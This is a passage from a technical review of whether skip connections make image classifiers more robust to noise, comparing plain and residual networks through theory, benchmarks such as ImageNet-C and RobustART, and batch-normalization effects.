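Their explanation concerns the path that an image takes through the network, from its input values x to the output of each block in turn. If the paths of two images from different classes nearly meet at some layer, a little noise can move one image onto the other's path, and it ends up in the wrong class. Ideally, the blocks would move the images by optimal transport, which assigns a destination T(x) to every image so that the total squared distance travelled is as small as possible. Each image would then move in a straight line:

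x(t) = (1 − t)x + tT(x), with t running from 0 to 1.

Gai and Zhang prove that such paths stay apart. If two images are a distance a apart at the start and b apart at the end, the distance between them never falls below

ab / √(a² + b²).

The proof starts from the fact that swapping the destinations of two images, x and x′, cannot shorten the total squared distance, since T already makes it as small as possible. It follows that

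(T(x) − T(x′))·(x − x′) ≥ 0.

The squared distance between the images at time t is therefore at least (1 − t)²a² + t²b². This expression is smallest at t = a²/(a² + b²), and the square root of its minimum is the bound. For example, two images that are 10 apart at t = 0 and t = 1 stay at least about 7.1 apart in between, whereas without optimal transport they could trade places and meet halfway.

Residual networks should come closer to this ideal because weight decay shortens their steps. The step in a residual block is the output of its branch, which shrinks to zero as the weights do. Gai and Zhang derive a similar bound for plain layers, but it cannot hold for very small weights, because a plain layer with all its weights at zero moves x to zero.

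They also measured how straight the paths were. After rescaling each step to length 1, they divided the number of steps by the distance between the start and end points, so a straight path scores 1. On CIFAR images, networks with ten blocks scored about 2.2 with skip connections and 6.1 without.

These scores are weak evidence about robustness to noise. Reordering the channels of any layer in a plain network, along with the weights applied to them, doesn't change what the network computes, so its accuracy under noise stays the same. But the reordering changes how crooked the network's paths are, because each step compares a channel with the same-numbered channel in the next layer. Ten layers with unrelated outputs would score about 10 however well the network withstood noise. A skip connection forces the channels of neighbouring layers to line up, which straightens the paths whether or not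 it makes the network more robust.

The same problem affects another of their tests, on MNIST, in which they replaced the values of the most important units in one layer with those units' values from the previous layer. This hardly affected the residual network, but the plain network's accuracy fell rapidly. The replacement only undoes one layer's update to those units in a residual network, whereas in a plain network it inserts values from units that may be unrelated to them.

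The distance between paths does not depend on the order of the channels, so this objection does not apply to the theorem. The theorem also rules out one kind of fragility, in which a network squeezes two classes together and later pulls them apart, enlarging the noise. But it does not limit how far noise can move an image from its own path. Suppose two images lie at −1 and 1, and T is an increasing function of one variable that leaves both where they are. Their paths stay 2 apart. If T has a slope of 10 between 0.9 and 1, noise that lowers the second image from 1 to 0.9 moves its output from 1 to 0, halfway to the other class.

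### Fifteen sigmoid layers on MNIST

Lagzi's networks have 15 fully connected layers of 1,064 units each, with a skip connection around every layer in the residual version. The units use the sigmoid function f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. The residual network computes

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + f(Wxₜ + b),

and the plain one omits the first xₜ. Lagzi added uniformly distributed noise to the MNIST digits, with ten random draws at each maximum amplitude.

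At maximum noise amplitudes below 0.1, the plain network had less noise relative to signal in its last layer than the residual network. Above 0.1, the plain network's noise-to-signal ratio grew quickly. The plain network already misclassified noisy digits at 0.1, while the residual network did so only above 0.5. If the noise was symmetric around zero, amplitudes of 0.1 and 0.5 correspond to a σ of about 0.06 and 0.29.

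Lagzi reports these thresholds instead of accuracies. The residual network's clean error was 1.4% when all layers shared the same weights and 1.8% when each had its own, but Lagzi does not report the plain network's clean error. The plain network may have learned the task less well. A sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so backpropagated gradients shrink at least fourfold at each layer of a plain network unless large weights compensate.

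The noise-to-signal ratio does not predict the errors either. At an amplitude of about 0.1, the two networks had equal ratios, but only the plain network failed. This may be partly because Lagzi divides the noise by all the values in the last layer, including any part that is the same for every digit. In the residual network with separate weights, the branches produced the same output for all test images after the fourth layer. The later blocks therefore added a constant to the running sum, which lowers the ratio without helping to tell the digits apart. The same problem may affect Gai and Zhang's finding that noise changed the last layer of their residual network by a smaller fraction of its length. Labatie's χ avoids this problem because it counts only the variation between images as signal.

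The constant outputs also mean that most of the residual network's layers did little. Lagzi tested a training method that removes the last layer whenever its output barely differs from the previous layer's. This cut the network with separate weights to three layers, with an error of 1.7%, and the one with shared weights to five, with no loss of accuracy. The noise test therefore compared a plain network that sends noise through 15 layers with a residual network that needed only a few of its layers. A plain network of three to five layers might have done as well as the residual one.

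Sigmoid units may explain why the plain network handled weak noise better. A plain layer turns a small disturbance ξ into f′(Wx + b)·Wξ. Where the sigmoid is nearly flat, f′ is close to zero and the disturbance almost disappears, but a large disturbance can push the units off the flat part. The residual network's skip connection passes on even the weakest noise in full. Lagzi concludes that small noise always shrinks in the plain network, but the derivation omits W from the noise term. Shrinkage is certain only if W stretches no vector by a factor of 4 or more. ReLUs pass on noise at full strength whenever their input is positive, so a plain ReLU network may not have the same advantage under weak noise.

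The result is also limited because MNIST digits are nearly black and white. A network can remove moderate noise from them by treating every pixel as either dark or light, which would destroy most photographs. Lagzi's plain network was also unusually fragile, even for MNIST. Yan and colleagues' convolutional network, which has a skip connection, still classified nearly all digits correctly at more than three times the noise level at which Lagzi's plain network failed.

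### Removing skip connections from shallower networks

At about 20 layers, plain networks train nearly as well as residual ones, which makes them easier to compare. *Sparsity Meets Robustness* (2020) removed the skip connections from the 20-layer ResNet-20 in experiments with adversarial training. All four measured accuracies fell, one from 76.07% to 75.45% and the others by 0.03 to 0.86 percentage points. The paper describes skip connections as crucial, partly because removing them did more harm to a pair of networks with noise injected into their layers. For the single network, the differences are small enough that another training run might reverse them. The attacks were adversarial, so the result doesn't show how the two versions would respond to random noise.

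Individual skip connections also differ in importance. *Size Matters* (2021) counted four skip connections in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and disabled them in different combinations. Removing the first made the network worse, but removing only the third or only the fourth made no statistically detectable difference. Networks that differ only in a late skip connection perform about equally well without noise, so they could be useful for a noise test.

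### The same function with and without skip connections

In Yu and Tomasi's simplified networks, which have single-layer blocks and no batch normalization, adding 1 to each filter's centre weight for its own channel makes a plain block match a residual one, because a convolution is a weighted sum:

(W + I) ∗ x = W ∗ x + x,

where ∗ is convolution and I stands for the added ones. Both blocks then apply the same ReLU, so their outputs are identical.

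The two networks also train identically if they start out equivalent and receive the examples in the same order. Their weights differ only by a constant, so the loss has the same gradient with respect to both, and each training step changes both by the same amount. Weight decay needs an adjustment because it normally pulls the centre weights towards 0 in the plain network but towards the equivalent of 1 in the residual network.

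Yu and Tomasi tested this on CIFAR-10. The table gives the error on new, clean images for plain networks with the usual starting weights, plain networks with starting weights copied from a residual network, and the residual networks.

| Layers | Plain, usual start | Plain, residual start | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.63% | 11.21% | 11.31% |
| 32 | 13.49% | 10.85% | 11.43% |
| 44 | 22.13% | 11.59% | 11.82% |

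The 44-layer plain network makes about half as many errors with the residual start as with the usual one, which makes it at least as accurate as the residual network. The usual start also required a learning rate ten times lower at that depth. Besides adding ones to the weights, the residual start makes their random part much smaller. In a layer with 16 input channels, the random part has a standard deviation of 0.007, compared with 0.12 in the usual start.

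In exact arithmetic, the networks in the last two columns would be identical and give the same answers on every noisy image. Their results differ by up to 0.58 points because rounding errors, initially around 10⁻¹⁶, grew during training. For these simplified designs, any difference in robustness between ordinary plain and residual networks must therefore come from the starting weights or the training settings.

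The initial differences persisted through training. When the 32-layer residual network was written in plain form, its centre weights were still mostly around 0.9 after 200 passes through the data. Training had weakened the skip connections by about a tenth, a mild version of the damping that Yang and colleagues added on purpose. Over 30 blocks, a factor of 0.9 per block would leave about 4% of the direct copy of the input.

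Yu and Tomasi also measured noise stability in full-sized networks, with batch normalization and two layers per block. Their measure, the interlayer cushion, is

√n · ‖Jx‖ / (‖J‖_F · ‖x‖),

where x holds the n values that enter a block, J is the block's Jacobian and ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A random vector as long as x typically leaves the linearized block with a length of ‖J‖_F‖x‖/√n. The cushion therefore compares how strongly the block passes on x with how strongly it passes on random noise of the same length. A skip connection by itself has a cushion of 1. In the fifth of nine blocks in a 20-layer network, the average was 0.20 with the skip connection and 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ without it.

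These figures concern noise inside the network, not at its input. Taken literally, the plain figure would mean that a single block amplifies noise 3.7 million times as much as the signal. After two such blocks, ordinary 32-bit rounding errors would exceed the signal, and the network could not classify even clean images. The formula counts everything in x as signal, including what all images have in common, and the plain block may remove most of that while keeping the differences between images.

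The single-layer version of the cushion has another limitation. When Yu and Tomasi calculate it for a simplified residual network, they divide by the size of the weights without the 1s that the skip connection adds. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different cushions, depending on whether the 1s count as weights or as a skip connection. This makes sense for noise in the weights, because the size of that noise may depend on the size of the stored weights, but noise in the input has the same effect on both networks.

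Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *RepVGG*, use a similar equivalence to make networks faster. During training, each block adds up a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution and a copy of the input, each with its own batch normalization, and then applies a ReLU. After training, they merge the three branches into one 3 × 3 convolution. Since batch normalization is fixed by then, it can become part of the filter W before it:

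W′ = (γ/s)W and b′ = β − γm/s,

where m and s are the stored mean and standard deviation. A 1 × 1 filter is a 3 × 3 filter with zeros around the centre, and a copy of the input is a 1 × 1 filter with a weight of 1 from each channel to itself. Adding the three filters and the three constants gives a single plain layer. (Blocks that change the size of the image have no copy branch.)

The converted networks consist of plain layers and reach over 80% accuracy on ImageNet, while VGG-16, an older plain network, reaches a little over 72% even with batch normalization. The conversion leaves the function unchanged, so if a benchmark listed the training version as residual and the converted version as plain, the two would have the same accuracy under input noise, apart from rounding. The informative comparison is between the converted network and the same plain stack trained without the extra branches.

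A standard residual block has a ReLU between its layers, so the skip connection cannot be merged into a single filter. A plain block can compute the same function if it has extra channels that carry the input through the first layer, because a ReLU leaves non-negative values unchanged. *RMNet* (2021) presents a method for removing residual connections without changing the function a network computes.

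### What a fair test would hold fixed

A decisive test needs plain and residual networks with the same depth and the same clean accuracy. The 18-layer ImageNet networks from He and colleagues meet this condition almost exactly, and they are deep enough for theory to predict a clear difference. Sixteen of the layers are in eight blocks, so if each layer multiplied the noise-to-signal ratio by 1.05, χ would be 2.2 in the plain network and 1.2 in the residual one. With a factor of 1.21, the values would be 21 and 2.5. If trained networks behaved like random ones, the residual network would therefore tolerate between about two and eight times as much noise as the plain one.

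Deeper plain and residual networks are harder to match. Ding and colleagues cite a plain network that came within 2 points of ResNet-101 on ImageNet (74.6% compared with 76.6%), but it had 147 million weights and ResNet-101 had 45 million. A better candidate is DiracNet, a plain design that builds an adjustable copy of the input into each filter. They report that its 34-layer version reached 72.21% on ImageNet, compared with 72.83% for a residual network of the same depth. Because DiracNet still copies the input, it could show that the skip connection itself is unnecessary, but not whether the copy matters.

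Both networks in a pair must use the same normalization, and the test should include pairs with and without it, because in theory removing batch normalization could change how the two compare. The training recipe should also match, including the learning rate, the number of training steps and any random changes to the training images. Weight decay is harder to match because the best amount may differ between the two kinds of network, as it did for Gai and Zhang. Training both kinds at several strengths would show whether the ranking depends on it.

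The experiment needs several runs with different random seeds, because rounding errors alone changed Yu and Tomasi's results by more than half a point. Accuracy under noise may vary more. If its standard deviation between runs is 3 points, the difference between two averages of five runs each has a standard error of 1.9 points, so a gap of less than about 4 points would not be convincing.

The test should report accuracy across the whole range of σ and state the scale used for σ, since the accuracy ranking of Lagzi's networks changed as the noise grew. *RobustART* (2021) benchmarks 49 published network designs under adversarial, natural and system noise. Its open-source platform could host such a comparison, although its existing designs differ in much more than their skip connections.

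A third network, a plain one that starts with the weights of an equivalent residual network, would help to identify the cause. In Yu and Tomasi's simplified design, it must match the residual network under noise, so it is a useful check on the experiment. With standard blocks, extra channels can make the two networks equivalent at the start, but training can then change the weights that copy each block's input forward. If the plain network stayed as robust as the residual one, good starting weights would be enough for robustness. If it became less robust but stayed accurate on clean inputs, that would be evidence that a fixed skip connection preserves robustness during training, beyond the effect of the starting weights.

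## Comparisons between published image networks

Most measurements of accuracy under noise come from published networks that researchers tested unmodified. These networks recognize realistic photographs, and several groups have tested the same ones. But published plain and residual networks usually differ in much more than their skip connections. Most of these comparisons include VGG, a family of plain networks, and ResNet-50, a residual network, but their results conflict on which withstands noise better.

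### Results on ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested AlexNet, three versions of VGG and two residual networks, all trained only on clean photographs. In the table, the error under noise is the corruption error multiplied by AlexNet's average error of 88.6%, and the rise is the error under noise minus the clean error. The relative mCE covers all fifteen corruptions.

| Network | Clean error | Corruption error, Gaussian noise | Error under Gaussian noise | Rise in error | Relative mCE |
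|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 89% | 45 points | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 97 | 86% | 55 points | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 89 | 79% | 51 points | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8% | 82 | 73% | 47 points | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 87 | 77% | 47 points | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 80 | 71% | 47 points | 105.0 |

The residual network ResNet-50 has a corruption error 9 points lower than the original VGG-19, but most of that difference disappears when VGG-19 is given batch normalization, which ResNet-50 already has. Adding it lowered VGG-19's corruption error by 7 points, leaving it 2 points above ResNet-50.

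Clean accuracy could explain those 2 points. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, the clean error falls by 6.3 points and the corruption error by 7. On a straight line between the two, a residual network with a clean error of 25.8% would have a corruption error of 82, the same as the normalized VGG-19. A line based on two networks is crude, but it shows no sign of an extra benefit from skip connections. The original VGG-19 has a corruption error 5 points above the line.

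Comparing the rise in error leads to the same conclusion. Noise raises the error of the normalized VGG-19 and both residual networks by 47 percentage points each, although their errors on clean images range from 24% to 30%.

The normalized VGG-19 and ResNet-18 are also close in depth. For an 18-layer pair, the theory for random weights predicts that the residual network tolerates about two to eight times as much noise as the plain one. On ImageNet-C, σ grows by a factor of about 1.5 with each severity step, so a network that tolerates even twice as much noise could handle almost two more steps for the same loss of accuracy. ResNet-18 should therefore lose far less accuracy than VGG-19, but it loses the same amount and makes more errors in total. Either training removes most of the predicted difference, or something else about VGG-19, possibly its size, makes up for the missing skip connections.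 VGG-19 has 144 million weights, while ResNet-18 has about 12 million.

The residual networks have a lower relative mCE than the normalized VGG-19, but noise contributes little to that gap. Elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression account for nearly half of the difference between the normalized VGG-19 and ResNet-50, while the three kinds of noise account for about a twentieth.

All five later networks have a higher relative mCE than AlexNet, and Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute the networks' gains on corrupted images mostly to better overall accuracy.

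ImageNet-P, which uses milder noise, measures whether a network's predictions stay the same. ResNet-50's prediction changed on 14% of the noisy frames, the normalized VGG-19's on 16%, and those of ResNet-18 and the original VGG-19 on about 18% each. The ranges for plain and residual networks again overlap.

Networks with skip connections differ more from one another than ResNet-50 does from the normalized VGG-19. The next table adds ResNeXt, which has parallel paths in each branch, and DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its group, concatenated instead of added.

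| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8% | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNeXt-50's error on clean images is only 1 point lower than ResNet-50's, but its mean corruption error (mCE) is 8.5 points lower. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute such gains to combining more features and to greater capacity, and the larger version of each design is indeed more robust.

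These scores average over all corruptions. In the separate results for noise, DenseNets again did better than ResNets, as did multigrid networks, which process the image at several scales in every layer. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that having a coarse version of the image alongside the fine detail helps a network suppress pixel noise.

### Studies that favour VGG

Early tests of plain networks found VGG the most robust. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) added Gaussian noise to 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The noise had a σ of 10 to 100 on a 0–255 scale, or 0.04 to 0.39 on a 0–1 scale, about the same range as in ImageNet-C. They tested two eight-layer networks (one a version of AlexNet), VGG-16, and GoogLeNet, which applies filters of several sizes in parallel. At σ = 90, the four networks averaged less than 20% accuracy, although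 people could still recognize the pictures easily.

VGG-16 was the most accurate and most resilient of the four networks, and it and GoogLeNet lost accuracy more slowly than the eight-layer networks. Dodge and Karam suggest that deeper networks have more room to learn features that noise does not affect. None of the four has skip connections, so the experiment cannot compare plain networks with residual ones. The results do suggest that going from 8 to about 20 layers need not make a trained plain network more fragile.

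The ranking also depends on the task. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Deep Learning Models for Face Recognition* (2017) reports that a VGG network again withstood noise best in face verification (deciding whether two photographs show the same person). But GoogLeNet, which had done better than the AlexNet-type networks on ImageNet, was the most fragile of the four models, behind even AlexNet.

*Effects of Degradations on Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Roy, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) compares six networks, including a residual network, trained on clean images and tested with noise at σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. One dataset consisted of 12,000 coloured digits on photographic backgrounds, and the other of 6,899 photographs in eight classes, such as cats, cars and flowers. One test added the same noise to all three colour channels, and the other added independent noise to each.

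In both tests, VGG-16 and VGG-19 lost accuracy more slowly than ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and MobileNet. CapsuleNet, a six-layer network that works with small groups of units instead of single ones, was more robust than any of them. It was the most accurate under impulse noise when about 20% to 80% of the pixels were damaged, but it was less accurate than the conventional networks on clean photographs. Roy and colleagues plot these accuracies as curves without listing the values.

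They conclude that deeper networks are more sensitive to noise. However, the networks differ in several other ways:

| Network | Layers | Weights (millions) | Skip connections | Batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 16 | 138.4 | No | No |
| VGG-19 | 19 | 143.7 | No | No |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 25.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Inception-v3 | 48 | 27.2 | No | Yes |
| MobileNet | 28 | 4.2 | No | Yes |
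| CapsuleNet | 6 | 8.2 | No | No |

Skip connections probably do not explain why ResNet-50 fell behind VGG, because Inception-v3 and MobileNet also fell behind and have no skip connections. All three networks are deeper than VGG, have fewer weights and use batch normalization, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences.

Roy and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of depth by replacing CapsuleNet's first layers with 13 convolutional layers from VGG-19. The new network reached 99.8% on clean photographs, about 6 points more than CapsuleNet, but its accuracy fell faster under noise. Noise also changed the output of its last convolutional layer more. This fits their explanation, but depth alone cannot explain the faster drop, because the 15-layer combined network was also more fragile than the 19-layer VGG-19.

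Roy and colleagues' results differ most from those on ImageNet-C in the effect of normalization. On ImageNet-C, the original VGG-19 loses more accuracy to noise than ResNet-50 does, and adding normalization removes the difference. In Roy and colleagues' tests, the networks without normalization are the most robust. The noise levels may explain part of this, since the strongest noise in those tests has a σ of 1, compared with 0.38 in ImageNet-C. Normalization could help under moderate noise but hurt under heavy noise, when the stored means and variances no longer fit the data. The datasets also differ greatly in size and difficulty, and Roy and colleagues did not test a normalized VGG.

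The ranking changed again under adversarial noise, where ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and MobileNet did well and VGG and CapsuleNet did poorly. Roy and colleagues also added a block with a fixed blur filter and a trainable filter to VGG-19 and trained the network on clean images. Its accuracy improved by up to 68% under colour noise and impulse noise but fell by 6% on clean images.

### Comparisons with human vision

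VGG and ResNet-50 rank differently again in two experiments with human participants. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, tested VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 on images of ten dog breeds. They used noise with σ from 40 to 200 on the 0–255 scale, going that high because people were still highly accurate at 100. People classified about 93% of the clean images correctly, roughly as many as the networks, but did much better than all three under noise. Continuing to train the networks on noisy images (fine-tuning) narrowed the gap but did not close it.

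Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, then used eight animal classes that are easier to tell apart, showed people each picture for only a tenth of a second, and replaced Inception-v3 with GoogLeNet. After fine-tuning on noise, ResNet-50 was the best of the three networks on noisy images, though people were still more accurate at the highest noise levels. VGG-16 was the best on blurred images after the networks were fine-tuned on blur.

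Both experiments are too small to rank networks with similar accuracy. The first used 100 pictures for the noise test and the second used 80. An accuracy of 50% on 80 pictures has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points.

The procedure also inflates the scores. It begins with the noisiest version of a picture and counts a correct answer at any level as correct at all lower noise levels. With ten classes, independent random guesses at the five levels would score 41% at the lowest level instead of 10%.

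Fine-tuning can change a network's robustness as much as a new design does. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, fine-tuned VGG-16 on noisy images with σ up to 100 on a 0–255 scale. The area under its accuracy curve rose from 0.58 to 0.79 on one set of object photographs and from 0.34 to 0.54 on a harder one. The second experiment with people therefore shows that ResNet-50 adapted better to noise during fine-tuning, but not necessarily that it was more robust beforehand.

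### Networks trained with the same recipe

*RobustART* removes some of these differences by training all its networks on ImageNet in the same way. Each network trained for up to 100 passes through the data, with the same schedule for lowering the learning rate and the same random crops, flips and colour changes. The transformers used a different optimizer (the rule that updates the weights) from the convolutional networks, because transformers train poorly with the convolutional networks' optimizer.

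The five best designs on ImageNet-C were ResNeXt-101, WideResNet-101, ResNet-152, ResNet-101 and RepVGG-B3, in that order. The first two were also the most accurate on clean images. In most families, larger networks were both more accurate and more robust, which is another reason to distrust comparisons between networks of different sizes. The exceptions were lightweight designs for mobile devices, which did not reliably improve with size.

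RepVGG-B3 is the most relevant of the five, since its blocks can merge into plain layers after training. Its fifth place shows that a network without skip connections at test time can withstand corruptions better than most designs with skip connections. But RepVGG-B3 does have skip connections during training, so the result does not show that a plain network trained in the ordinary way would do as well. WideResNet-101 ranks higher than RepVGG-B3, with almost the same clean accuracy and number of weights. The ranking again covers all fifteen corruptions, so it may not hold for noise alone.

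The benchmark also compares convolutional networks with vision transformers. Each transformer block has an attention layer, which exchanges information between image patches, followed by a small fully connected network. Both parts have skip connections around them, so ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16 are two kinds of residual network.

RobustART describes its ImageNet-C score, where higher is better, as 100 minus the mCE, but the values are closer to average accuracies. For Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet-50, 100 minus the mCE is 23, while the average accuracy works out at 39%. RobustART reports 41.4 for its own ResNet-50.

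| Network | Training | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Shared recipe | 41.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Shared recipe with AugMix | 44.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Pre-training on ImageNet-21K | 42.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Shared recipe | 30.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Shared recipe with dropout | 40.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | Recipe designed for transformers | 41.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | Pre-training on ImageNet-21K | 50.2 |

AugMix blends several randomly altered versions of each training image, and ImageNet-21K is a larger collection of photographs that includes many more classes.

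With the shared recipe, ResNet-50 led ViT-B/16 by 11 points. RobustART concludes from this and similar results that convolutional networks are more robust to natural noise than transformers of comparable size. But ViT-B/16 also had lower clean accuracy with that recipe, at 66.7% compared with ResNet-50's 76.3%. The recipe designed for transformers raised its clean accuracy to 75.1% and brought its ImageNet-C score level with ResNet-50's. With pre-training on the larger collection, ViT-B/16 led by 7.5 points.

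The recipe thus changed the result for one residual design by 20 points, while the normalized VGG-19 and ResNet-50 differ by 2 in corruption error under Gaussian noise. The scales differ, but the contrast is large enough that any small difference between published networks is hard to attribute to skip connections.

Comparing networks trained with the same recipe is unfair if the recipe suits one design better. Switching from the optimizer usually used for convolutional networks to the one used for transformers raised the ImageNet-C score of MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, from 30.2 to 36.5, but mostly made ResNets less robust. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet-C score and slightly raised ViT-B/16's. A better comparison would tune the recipe separately for each design and then match the networks on clean accuracy.

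The way a residual branch processes the image also seems to matter. Swin transformers restrict attention to small windows and, like convolutional networks, reduce the image size in stages. Their pattern of robustness resembled that of convolutional networks more than ViT's. They were more robust than ViT to natural noise and less robust to adversarial noise. RobustART suggests that the local windows and staged design may be responsible. All three kinds of network have skip connections, so these differences must come from other parts of the design or from training.

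### Noise inside the hardware

Analog chips, which save energy by computing with physical quantities such as voltages, add noise inside the network, and which network is more robust depends on where that noise enters. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, added equally strong Gaussian noise after every layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalization. Accuracy fell halfway to chance at a σ of 0.154 for VGG-11 and 0.494 for ResNet-18, although both were about 87% accurate without noise. They credit the skip connections, which bypass some of the noisy layers, but a network with larger internal values would also withstand the same absolute noise better. After training with noise, the halfway points were 2.957 and 3.023, so most of ResNet-18's advantage disappeared. VGG was more robust when Fagbohungbe and Qian (2020), in *Benchmarking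 Inference Performance of Deep Learning Models on Analog Devices*, added noise to the weights of ImageNet networks. With noise at 10% of the standard deviation of each layer's weights, VGG-16 kept its accuracy of 90%, while ResNet-50 fell from 93% to 24%. They attribute this to VGG-16's larger number of weights. Neither experiment added noise to the images, so the results don't establish which network is more robust to input noise.

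## Normalization, pooling and first-layer filters

Adding batch normalization to VGG-19 lowered its corruption error under Gaussian noise by 7 points, while the normalized VGG-19 and ResNet-50 differ by only 2 points. The size of the first filters and how a network shrinks the image can also affect accuracy under noise. Published plain and residual networks often differ in these choices too, so readers can easily mistake their effects for those of skip connections.

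### Stored statistics under noise

Batch normalization keeps using the stored mean and variance of clean images when the input is noisy. Take a channel whose values on clean images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the scale γ be 1 and the shift β be 0. Suppose that noise in the image adds an independent disturbance of variance 1 to this channel. Its variance is then 2, but the network still divides by 1. The ReLU that follows gives these outputs:

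| | Clean image | Noisy, stored statistics | Noisy, new statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean after the ReLU | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation after the ReLU | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.58 |

The noise has a mean of zero, but it raises the average output because the ReLU passes on large positive values and replaces large negative ones with zero. Later layers can add up these small shifts. Suppose a channel in the next layer sums 64 independent outputs of this kind. Its stored mean is 25.5 and its stored standard deviation is 4.7, but under noise its mean is 36.1. After normalization with the stored values, the channel averages 2.3 instead of 0, and the next ReLU passes on about 95% of its values instead of half. Real filters have both positive and negative weights, so the shifts partly cancel.

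Normalizing with the mean and variance of the noisy images restores the range that later layers expect. This does not change the signal-to-noise ratio within a channel, so if noise made up half of the variance before, it still does. It can improve the ratio when the next layer combines channels, because it shrinks the noisiest channels most. For example, suppose two channels each have a signal variance of 1, with noise variances of 0.1 and 3. Their sum has a signal-to-noise ratio of −1.9 decibels with the stored statistics and 1.4 decibels with the recalculated ones.

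### Re-estimating the statistics

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this correction on ImageNet-C. It needs no labels and leaves the weights alone. Since a few images give only a rough estimate, they combine it with the stored value:

new mean = (N · stored mean + n · test mean) / (N + n),

and likewise for the variance. Here n is the number of test images, and N gives the stored statistics as much influence as N images would have. With N = 16 and n = 8, a stored variance of 1 and a noisy variance of 2 combine to 1.33.

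Re-estimating the batch normalization statistics from all 50,000 images for each corruption and severity lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 62.2. Its average error on the three kinds of noise fell from 73.3% to 58.4%, a bigger drop than for blur, weather or digital corruptions. Conversely, with statistics from noisy images, the network misclassified 94% of clean ones, compared with about 24% normally.

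Schneider and colleagues conclude that changes in the means and variances explain most of the loss of accuracy on corrupted images. That conclusion seems too strong for noise. Noise raised ResNet-50's error by 49 points, and using new means and variances removed only 15 of them. The remaining increase presumably comes from noise that stays in the channels after rescaling, or from changes that a mean and a variance do not capture.

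The correction works with few images if the stored statistics keep some influence. The table gives ResNet-50's mCE:

| Test images (n) | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 63.2 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 61.9 |

Even one image helps at N = 16, because a convolutional channel averages over many positions. At N = 1, the estimate is so poor that the network does worse than AlexNet, whose score is 100 by definition. A device that receives images one at a time can instead keep a running average, which Schneider and colleagues found nearly as good as using the full set.

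The images must have the same kind of corruption. When Schneider and colleagues mixed all corruptions and severities, the new statistics lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The images also need to come from a mix of classes, since a batch containing only dogs would have the statistics of dog images. The benefit may disappear in networks trained on far more data. A ResNeXt-101 pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images had an mCE of 51.7 with the stored statistics and 51.6 with new ones, whereas the version trained only on ImageNet improved from 66.6 to 56.7.

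More complex methods also train the network on unlabelled test images, for instance by using its own predictions as labels. This can change which features the network uses, which new normalization statistics cannot do, but the network may then be trained on its own mistakes.

Some networks have no stored statistics at all. Group normalization computes a mean and variance for groups of channels within each image, and Fixup chooses starting weights that let a residual network train without normalization. Schneider and colleagues compared their mCE with that of batch normalization:

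| Network | Batch norm, stored | Group norm | Fixup | Batch norm, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 72.4 | 72.0 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 69.0 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.3 | 65.4 | 67.6 | 58.0 |

The alternatives do slightly better than batch normalization with stored statistics but much worse than batch normalization with new ones. Schneider and colleagues think that noise also shifts the activations in networks without batch normalization, but that the shift is harder to correct because no layer keeps a separate mean and variance for each channel. Users can correct the statistics without retraining, so networks may rank differently after adapting to the noise than they do by their published scores.

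### Networks with and without batch normalization

Removing batch normalization made a much bigger difference on small images. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained two plain VGG networks and a 28-layer wide residual network on clean CIFAR-10 images, with and without it. The residual network used Fixup in the version without normalization and kept a single normalization layer before the classifier. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities:

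| Network | Batch norm | Clean | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-8 | No | 87.9% | 65.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| VGG-8 | Yes | 88.7% | 56.4% | 65.4% | 51.2% |
| VGG-13 | No | 91.7% | 64.5% | 70.9% | 63.3% |
| VGG-13 | Yes | 93.0% | 43.6% | 56.8% | 49.7% |
| Wide residual | One layer | 94.6% | 63.3% | 71.7% | 66.7% |
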